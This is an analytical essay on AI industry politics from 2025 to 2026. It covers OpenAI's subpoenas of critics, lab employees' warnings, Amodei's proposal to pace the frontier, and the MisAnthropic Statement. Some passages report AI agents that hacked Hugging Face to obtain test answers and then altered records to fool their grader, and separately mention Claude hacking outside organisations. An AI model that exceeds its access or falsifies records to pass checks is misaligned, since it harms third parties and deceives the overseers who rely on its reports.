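OpenAI's next dispute with its critics also involved SB 53. By 2025 OpenAI was trying to restructure into a more conventional for-profit company, and Musk was suing it for abandoning its charitable mission. Musk, who had a rival company, xAI, had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI that February. Several nonprofits also opposed the restructuring. In June two watchdogs, one of them The Midas Project, published "The OpenAI Files", which Nolan (2025) describes as a collection of legal documents, press reports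 and insider accounts that raised concerns about the company's leadership and commitment to safety.

OpenAI then used the Musk lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). A subpoena is a legal order to provide evidence, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to people outside the case.

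One recipient of OpenAI's subpoenas was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a three-employee nonprofit that had sponsored SB 53. In a thread quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he says a sheriff's deputy knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally.

OpenAI's subpoena covered any documents about any part Musk had in founding Encode, and any communications with him or Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none. It also covered every document about SB 53 or its "potential impact on OpenAI", according to The Verge's article *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars.

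Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, received similar demands. He told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*). Insurance brokers later refused to cover the group, and he blamed press coverage of the subpoena. He said that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation.

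OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company was looking for conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon described the subpoenas as a normal part of defending the company against Musk. The Decoder reports that he also called sending a sheriff's deputy standard procedure and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, but had only commented on how to fit it with other rules. According to The Verge, however, OpenAI publicly fought the bill.

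OpenAI had some grounds for suspicion. Musk was a competitor who had tried to buy the company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his side in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Kwon also found it odd that The Midas Project had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old and had never taken money from Musk. Kwon was roughly right about the timing, since Musk first sued about 19 months earlier, at the end of February 2024. But many people became interested in OpenAI's charitable status around then, so the timing does not show that Musk funded the group.

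The breadth of the demands is much harder to defend. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Records of payments from Musk, or messages to him, would have shown whether he was behind a group, but a list of the journalists and legislators the group had spoken to would mostly have shown how it campaigned. It is also hard to see how Encode's work on SB 53 could help decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk.

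Later that August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI's enquiries into Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling did not settle whether the questions about SB 53 were proper.

Some OpenAI staff objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His post was good evidence that employees could now criticise the company in public, although he was evidently unsure that this was safe.

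SB 53 became law despite the subpoenas. Calvin had kept quiet about the subpoena until the governor signed the bill, because he did not want to distract from it, so the public heard about OpenAI's questions too late to consider them while the bill was being debated. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October despite criticism of the subpoenas, and in May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

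### What silence is worth

When a company punishes criticism, outsiders can learn much less from its staff's silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that ten people have left it without criticising it. If they could speak freely, each would independently have a 20% chance of complaining after working at a careless lab and a 2% chance after working at a careful one. Their silence would then lower the outsider's probability that the lab is careless from 50% to about 12%. If an exit agreement deterred nine out of ten complaints, those chances would fall to 2% and 0.2%, and the same silence would lower the probability only to about 45%.

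| Former employees | Chance of ten silences at a careless lab | Chance of ten silences at a careful lab | Belief that the lab is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can speak freely | 11% | 82% | 12% |
| Could lose their equity | 82% | 98% | 45% |

The ten silences lower the outsider's belief that the lab is careless from 50% to 12% if there is no agreement, but only to 45% if there is one. Someone who didn't know about the agreement would have settled on 12% and would have to raise that to 45% on learning of it, even though the lab's safety work had not changed. OpenAI's exit agreements weakened silence as evidence in this way for five years, from 2019 to 2024.

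A careful lab loses the most from silencing its staff. If honest former employees were free to criticise it, people could believe their praise or take their silence as a good sign. The lab's own assurances also become less convincing when nobody is free to contradict them. A binding promise never to punish criticism would be a good costly signal, of the kind Toner and her co-authors call tying hands, because it would carry little risk for a well-run lab and a great deal for a badly run one.

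Nobody has measured how much credibility OpenAI lost. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy" and brought up accusations by his former directors, but the jury found for OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders are uneasy about OpenAI's new foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. The damage seems to have been greatest among people who already followed how OpenAI was run. Most of its customers had probably never heard of the exit agreements.

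Intimidation can work even when it damages a company's reputation. The exit agreements kept most former employees quiet for years. Intimidation can also frighten people nobody has threatened, and some groups were reportedly afraid to sign the MisAnthropic Statement in November 2026.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020, when it told Gebru to withdraw the "stochastic parrots" paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying. Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standards.

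Google had a somewhat better claim to control Gebru's paper than Altman had to control Toner's. Gebru was an employee writing under Google's name, while Toner wrote for a university and her job at OpenAI was to supervise Altman. But Google had hired Gebru to find ethical problems with AI, and it was suppressing that kind of work. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, and the dispute brought the paper far more readers.

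It also gave people a reason to doubt Google's other research on the harms of AI. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Readers of a favourable paper from such a company cannot tell whether the researchers found no serious problems or had to leave them out.

### Asking who pays

It is still fair to ask who funds a critic. Musk's complaints about OpenAI would have helped his own company if he had won. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports. That was a fairer response to a suspected campaign by a rival than questioning a three-person nonprofit about its lobbying, because the request targeted the rival.

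The same question applies to Toner's paper. CSET started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky then led. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president of Anthropic, the company the paper praised. There is no sign that this influenced what Toner and her co-authors wrote, and anyone could check that Anthropic had delayed Claude's release. Readers of a comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would still want to know about the connection.

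Critics can also be more believable when their criticism goes against their financial interests. Kokotajlo and Achiam criticised OpenAI although they stood to gain if it prospered. An outside group can earn some of the same trust by publishing its donor list, without handing over its conversations with journalists or former employees.

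## The warnings of September 2026 and the charge that they were marketing

In early 2024 OpenAI was still using exit agreements to stop former employees from criticising it. Two years later it endorsed an open letter in which hundreds of its staff warned that AI development might get out of control. Anthropic endorsed the same letter, and in September 2026 its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Many people found the warnings alarming, but others suspected that companies would publicise them only if doing so was good for business.

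### The employees' letter

The letter followed a serious accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit flaws in software. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, copies of the model working as agents found a way to communicate and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. They then altered records of their work to fool the program that graded them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

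Later that month, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing all frontier AI development at once. According to Fortune (2026), this would mean verifying that a slowdown was happening and holding every company to the same rules at the same time.

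The Decoder points out that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. People who disagreed about the danger could therefore sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks humanity has to slow down to survive, while his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought there should be a plan for one.

By the evening of 28 July, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi quotes. These percentages are rough because the count relies on LinkedIn for the size of each company. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

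The organisers never mention extinction, so if they wanted to advertise AI's terrifying power, they did it badly. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that they were playing down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi thinks the organisers were deliberately vague to get more signatures.

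### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* sets out Coxon's argument more exactly. He claimed that the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He said researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

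He had no secret misconduct to reveal. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. So his charge of irresponsibility was mainly an objection to taking part in the race, and anyone outside the company could have made it. His contribution as an insider was a report of what his colleagues believed.

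According to Coxon, AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said this was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that a third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said more senior employees were generally more worried.

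### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a similar swarm with greater abilities could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

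Amodei thought the pause demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers had something to study. He believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is close to Bostrom's case for pausing late.

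He proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Labs in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination would be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. It did not promise to slow down alone, which fits its decision in February to drop its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Critics fairly complained that Amodei's essay did not name a single model that Anthropic would delay, although the company had held back Mythos Preview in April.

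Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Five months earlier, Altman had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing. Musk first replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not endorse any particular policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not solve Amodei's main problem, because if AI systems are improving their successors inside a lab, keeping those systems from the public does not slow that work.

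President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Vice President JD Vance asked why the biggest companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, which fiercely opposes the proposal.

Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Alberto credits the phrase to Xi Jinping, though it more likely came from China's foreign ministry. The objection is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate while also wanting to keep advanced chips from it and prevent it from overtaking America during a slowdown.

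Even so, the two governments soon set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed laws to limit how fast AI could improve itself, but still rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

### Danger as a selling point

Critics said the warnings helped sell the product, distracted from present harm, and invited rules that would protect the companies already in the lead. Each of these accusations needs different evidence.

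Gary Marcus called the September warnings "pre-IPO marketing", meaning that they were intended to raise Anthropic's valuation before it sold shares to the public. The company had already filed confidentially for an IPO. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was also promoting a potential market worth $30 trillion. The accusation assumes that investors who hear AI is capable enough to kill everyone will conclude that it is also capable enough to do office work.

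The marketing theory is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A bank might well want a model that is frighteningly good at finding software flaws, but it has much less reason to want one that its maker fears losing control of. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was also bad advertising for a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals.

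A company that persuades officials that its product resembles a weapon also risks losing the right to sell it. In June the White House used national security powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, The Next Web reports, and according to Fortune the models were unavailable for several weeks. Anthropic's warnings may not have caused the shutdown.

Investors might respond differently from customers. An investor who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone would lose everything in that case whether or not she owned Anthropic shares, so the danger gives her little reason to avoid them, while the technology's power gives her a reason to buy. But investors also pay for growth, so telling them just before a share sale that the product's abilities should improve more slowly is odd, unless the company expects its rivals to slow down too.

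thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, has another argument against the marketing charge. If the labs wanted to spread fear, they would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction, as he says they do, especially at Anthropic. This is reasonable evidence, but not conclusive. A company that did use danger in its advertising would still want to control what employees said, because an unplanned remark like Hubinger's can embarrass it.

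The charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms has less support. The 2024 experiments with news headlines found little sign that they distract ordinary readers, though the experiments could not measure how legislators spend their time. In September the two subjects were also harder to separate than usual, because the main example was the Hugging Face breach, a cyberattack that had already caused harm.

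### Whether the rules would protect Anthropic

The accusation of regulatory capture was already familiar. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

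California's SB 53, the best-known of those laws, is a poor example of regulatory capture. Anthropic had supported it, but most of the law's requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would have wanted the law to cover them.

By autumn 2026 Amodei was asking for much more than SB 53 required, and the accusation became more serious. The American Conservative predicts that his plan would create an "AI cartel" because new companies could not afford to comply, and warns that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, would be especially at risk. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly argues, from a libertarian standpoint, that fear of superintelligence is making the industry less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

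The cost of evaluators shows how this could happen. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, or $200 million a year. A law requiring every AI company to spend that much would destroy most of them. The law could exempt companies that do not train frontier models, but it would then begin to apply to a challenger just as that company became a serious competitor. Frontier companies already spend enormous sums on computing power, though, so an extra $200 million a year might not stop a challenger that could afford to train a frontier model.

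Limits on the speed of progress might protect the leader more than any paperwork would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading lab's best model scores 100 on some scale and gains 10 points a month, while a rival's scores 80 and gains 15. The rival catches up in four months. If the government limits every lab to 5 points a month, the rival stays 20 points behind while the limit lasts. If the government instead forbids anyone to go above 110 until safety research has advanced, the leader has to stop after a month and the rival can catch up after two, so this rule slows the frontier without preserving the leader's advantage.

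Amodei wanted limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress" and wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that labs are more likely to accept a slowdown that does not ruin them. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, so a slowdown that left everyone's commercial position unchanged would have suited it well. Whatever Amodei's reasons, lawmakers can choose rules that do not keep the competitors in their current order.

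They should also look closely at the evaluators. The American Conservative objects that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, has received money from Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. The connection is relevant but indirect, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The payment to Accenture is a more obvious problem, because an evaluator that depends on a company for $200 million a year has a strong reason not to upset it.

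Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf replies that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. Amodei did ask governments to make evaluators compulsory for frontier labs. Until governments do so, Anthropic's commitment is useful mainly as a source of information.

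### Alexander's three replies

In October Scott Alexander defended the labs' leaders on Astral Codex Ten. He called the stories about hidden motives "clearly false" and gave three reasons: experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried, the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

Besides the AI Impacts survey, Alexander cites people who gave up good jobs to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a non-profit and later estimated about a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Yann LeCun, by contrast, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

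This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, though they may still be exploiting it. A firm that sells burglar alarms has a commercial reason to talk about burglary, but burglary is real. A customer who learns that the police are also worried should take the danger seriously, but she has no reason to let the firm decide how many alarms she needs.

The leaders' early statements rule out the crudest version of the marketing charge, that they made up their fears to sell shares. Amodei was arguing about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he worked in biophysics. But his early sincerity does not settle what motivates him now. Someone who has feared AI for thirteen years can also want his company to win, and if several policies would reduce the danger, he may easily persuade himself that the one that suits his company is best.

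Altman's history is less reassuring than Amodei's. His public position has shifted several times since his warnings of 2015. Most recently, he mocked Anthropic's warnings in April 2026, then agreed with Amodei in September. He may have changed his mind because of the evidence, since his own company's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. But because his position has shifted so often, we can't infer much about what he thinks today from what he wrote in 2015.

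Alexander's argument that such plots would be dumb works best against the charge that fear is a sales technique. Polls that thezvi quotes suggest the publicity was going badly for the companies. Nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and AI chief executives were less popular than politicians. If the companies were campaigning to raise their share prices, the campaign should not have left voters wanting to stop their work.

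The argument is much weaker against the charge of regulatory capture. If tighter rules are likely anyway, a company can sensibly ask early for rules it can accept. A leader can also sensibly want everyone to slow down together. Neither would require a secret plot or mean that Amodei was lying about the danger.

The better critics do not accuse Amodei of lying. Karpf is willing to grant that his concern is genuine, and The American Conservative allows that he may have some benevolent intentions. Even Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, which accuses Anthropic of using fear to promote its share sale, says that most people who warn about AI are sincere. Alexander's first two replies show that AI leaders probably mean what they say, so the replies do not answer critics who already assume this. Karpf argues that Amodei worries a great deal about AI but not enough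 to delay the share sale, and that nobody should rely on an industry to restrain itself when restraint costs it money.

### How much a warning or a sacrifice shows

A simple calculation shows why Coxon's resignation was better evidence of sincerity than most executives' warnings. The numbers are invented. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker at an AI lab really believes that the technology could kill everyone. The speaker then makes a public warning. Of the people in that position who believe it, 80% would issue such a warning, but so would 50% of those who do not, because it might help the company or make them look important. A warning is therefore 1.6 times as likely from a believer. The odds of belief were 0.3 to 0.7, and they become

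(0.3 / 0.7) × 1.6 = 0.69

which is a probability of 0.69 / 1.69, or about 41%.

Suppose the speaker instead gives up valuable shares in protest. Perhaps 10% of believers would do this, and 2% of others, who might do it because they are tired of the job or want to be famous. A believer is then five times as likely to give up shares, so the listener's estimate that the speaker is a believer rises from 30% to about 68%.

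| What the speaker does | How many times as likely from a believer | Listener's belief that the speaker is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 30% |
| Issues a warning that might help the company | 1.6 | 41% |
| Issues a warning that embarrasses the company | 3.2 | 58% |
| Gives up shares | 5 | 68% |

A financial sacrifice is a costly signal, because someone who did not mean it would usually prefer to keep the money. Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. If he did not believe what he was saying, he could have waited to collect them. However, he still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he had not given up all his interest in the industry. His post also had more than 115 million views within about a day, and some people would accept a large loss for that much attention. Anyone who thinks attention was a strong motive might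 use a factor of two instead of five, which gives only 46%.

Hubinger kept his job and his shares, but he said something embarrassing about his employer. If 80% of believers would do that but only 25% of non-believers, his statement is 3.2 times as likely to come from a believer as from a non-believer. As evidence of belief, Amodei's essay falls somewhere between an ordinary warning and Hubinger's. It exposed Anthropic to accusations and unwelcome rules, but those rules might also have protected its lead.

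Repeating a warning adds little evidence that an executive is sincere, because whatever motive produced the first warning probably produced the later ones too. A listener who mistakenly treated ten warnings as separate pieces of evidence, and multiplied the odds of sincerity by 1.6 for each, would end up 98% sure that the executive was sincere.

All of this concerns whether the speaker believes the warning, not whether it is true. Followers of the American preacher William Miller were so sure Christ would return in October 1844 that they gave away their property, but he did not return.

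Lab employees have better evidence than Miller's followers did. They can study models that the public has not seen, and Axios argues that this makes it reckless to ignore them. Their access is most useful for judging what current models do, such as whether they notice they are being tested, which Coxon says is now an everyday occurrence. It is less useful for predicting whether people could control a superintelligence, since nobody inside a lab has seen one.

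People also choose to work at these labs partly because they already expect AI to become extremely powerful. Marks's observation that senior staff worry more could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that those who joined early, and so became senior, held that expectation most strongly from the start.

Suppose a listener is certain that the insiders are sincere and initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Suppose also that 60% of insiders would be worried if the danger were real, and 40% if it were not. Learning that one insider is worried then raises the listener's estimate only to about 14%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, not a measurement, as The Next Web stresses. Some serious researchers put the chance far lower, a few at almost zero.

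### The backlash and its backers

The warnings had an immediate effect on politics. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Soares had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington, but he said about six came with urgent questions. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned because he was working on faster and cheaper AI chips and thought AI was already progressing too fast.

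Opponents organised almost as quickly. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR. These arguments were already circulating, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

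Johnston traces much of this activity to accounts connected with the AI industry and the White House. They include those of the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and of Alliance for the Future, which campaigns against regulation and does not disclose its donors. They also include that of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

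Johnston is a party to this dispute, as he founded The Midas Project, the watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, and wants AI companies to face more scrutiny. He concedes that many well-funded groups are also trying to publicise the risks of AI. He also found heavy posting from people with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

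His evidence supports the claim that people with a financial interest promoted the backlash, but not that they created it. He chose accounts that were already spreading the message, so his collection cannot show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. The sudden increase does not prove coordination either, because a post that more than 100 million people have seen will provoke many replies at once even if nobody organises them. A better test would apply the same searches to the accounts that promoted Coxon's post and compare how closely each side repeated the same phrases at the same time.

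The membership of Leading the Future also makes it harder to argue that the September warnings were a joint plan by OpenAI and Anthropic. Texas Public Radio notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the group's founders. Accounts linked to the group helped spread a backlash against the warnings, in which some people accused OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to entrench their power. At the same time, OpenAI's chief executive was endorsing Amodei's call to slow down. OpenAI's leaders may disagree with each other, or the company may want allies on both sides.

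People on every side have financial reasons to say what they say. Jensen Huang has been one of the loudest opponents of a slowdown, and his company Nvidia, which sells chips to most AI developers, would lose sales if one happened. Neither those sales nor Anthropic's share sale shows that Huang or Amodei is wrong about the danger.

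## The MisAnthropic Statement of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about ninety people who agree on little else about AI signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence text calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories say Anthropic warns that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that such AI could put too much power in a few hands, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They ask people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

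In a short preamble, the signatories explain why they singled out Anthropic. Its rivals are racing too, but the signatories think only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead in business and politics.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. CAIS had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Amodei signed. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that comes to believe its own dominance is the greater good. xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, listed Hendrycks as an adviser when Elon Musk launched it in 2023. The statement's title borrows Musk's favourite insult for Anthropic, according to Dellinger (2026) in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, though Musk did not sign.

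Nate Soares of MIRI signed the statement, along with the leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, who want to stop frontier AI development. Guillaume Verdon also signed. Under the name Beff Jezos, he founded effective accelerationism, a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres, one of that movement's best-known critics, and Gary Marcus signed too. Other signatories include the head of the Authors Guild, a co-founder of Hugging Face, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics.

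Some signatories have relevant expertise. Oliver Hart won his Nobel Prize for work on contracts, including who should control a firm, and several signatories do research on AI safety. A medal in mathematics does not make anyone an authority on AI companies, and nobody on the first day's list named Anthropic as a current or former employer.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, which it has to file before selling shares to the American public, describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. This could give the company an advantage over its competitors, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) calls recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan.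 By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this.

The signatories are right that Anthropic is trying to build the thing it warns about. Whether that is wrong depends on whether its old argument holds that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. The company did not hide the danger from investors, which would have been a different and worse fault. Its prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes passages on self-improvement, according to which a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound in ways that are hard to detect, and the company might not notice a big acceleration "until after it has occurred".

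These warnings are weaker evidence of candour than they look, because shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk. Mowshowitz also finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Investors and the public therefore heard about the same risks, but with a different emphasis.

Amodei did not answer the signatories directly on the day of the listing, but he discussed the same subject in an interview with CNBC. He compared AI's help with research to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60, and said Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes the interview and cites METR's finding that Anthropic was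 developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

On Amodei's scale that would be 120 miles an hour. He was speaking loosely, and METR may have measured from a different starting point, so the two figures do not show that he misled anyone. But it is odd to call this a slowdown when, even by his own comparison, Anthropic is going 50% faster than before.

At the Nasdaq's opening bell he went further and promised unconditionally that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that pacing has to happen across the industry. On that reading, Anthropic would carry on if OpenAI did not slow down, even though the speech implied that it would wait.

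### The weakened pledges

The complaint about safety pledges refers mainly to the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's promise to pause. The campaign website *Do not accept* lists this promise first among the safety pledges that AI companies have broken.

Anthropic did not drop the promise "quietly", however, since it published its reasons and Holden Karnofsky defended the change under his own name. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* discussed the change soon afterwards and warned of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments again.

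Less prominent changes fit the word better. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the lawyer from Encode whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, published a list of his reasons for doubting Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it included a separate "frontier compliance framework", weaker than the main policy, with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. This gap is important if the main danger is AI improving itself inside the lab. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic had said these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back.

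Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of his own: Anthropic had supported SB 53, delayed Mythos, filtered biological content aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China, and put 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. He pointed out that a critic could find a hidden motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a good deal by taking these steps, but thinks it had little choice in several cases.

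The best item on Amodei's list is probably Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted it to remove some restrictions on military use of its models. A company that cared only about its safety branding would hardly have chosen this dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to hostile governments. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that in August a Californian judge called this unlawful retaliation, though an appeals court upheld a separate designation a month later.

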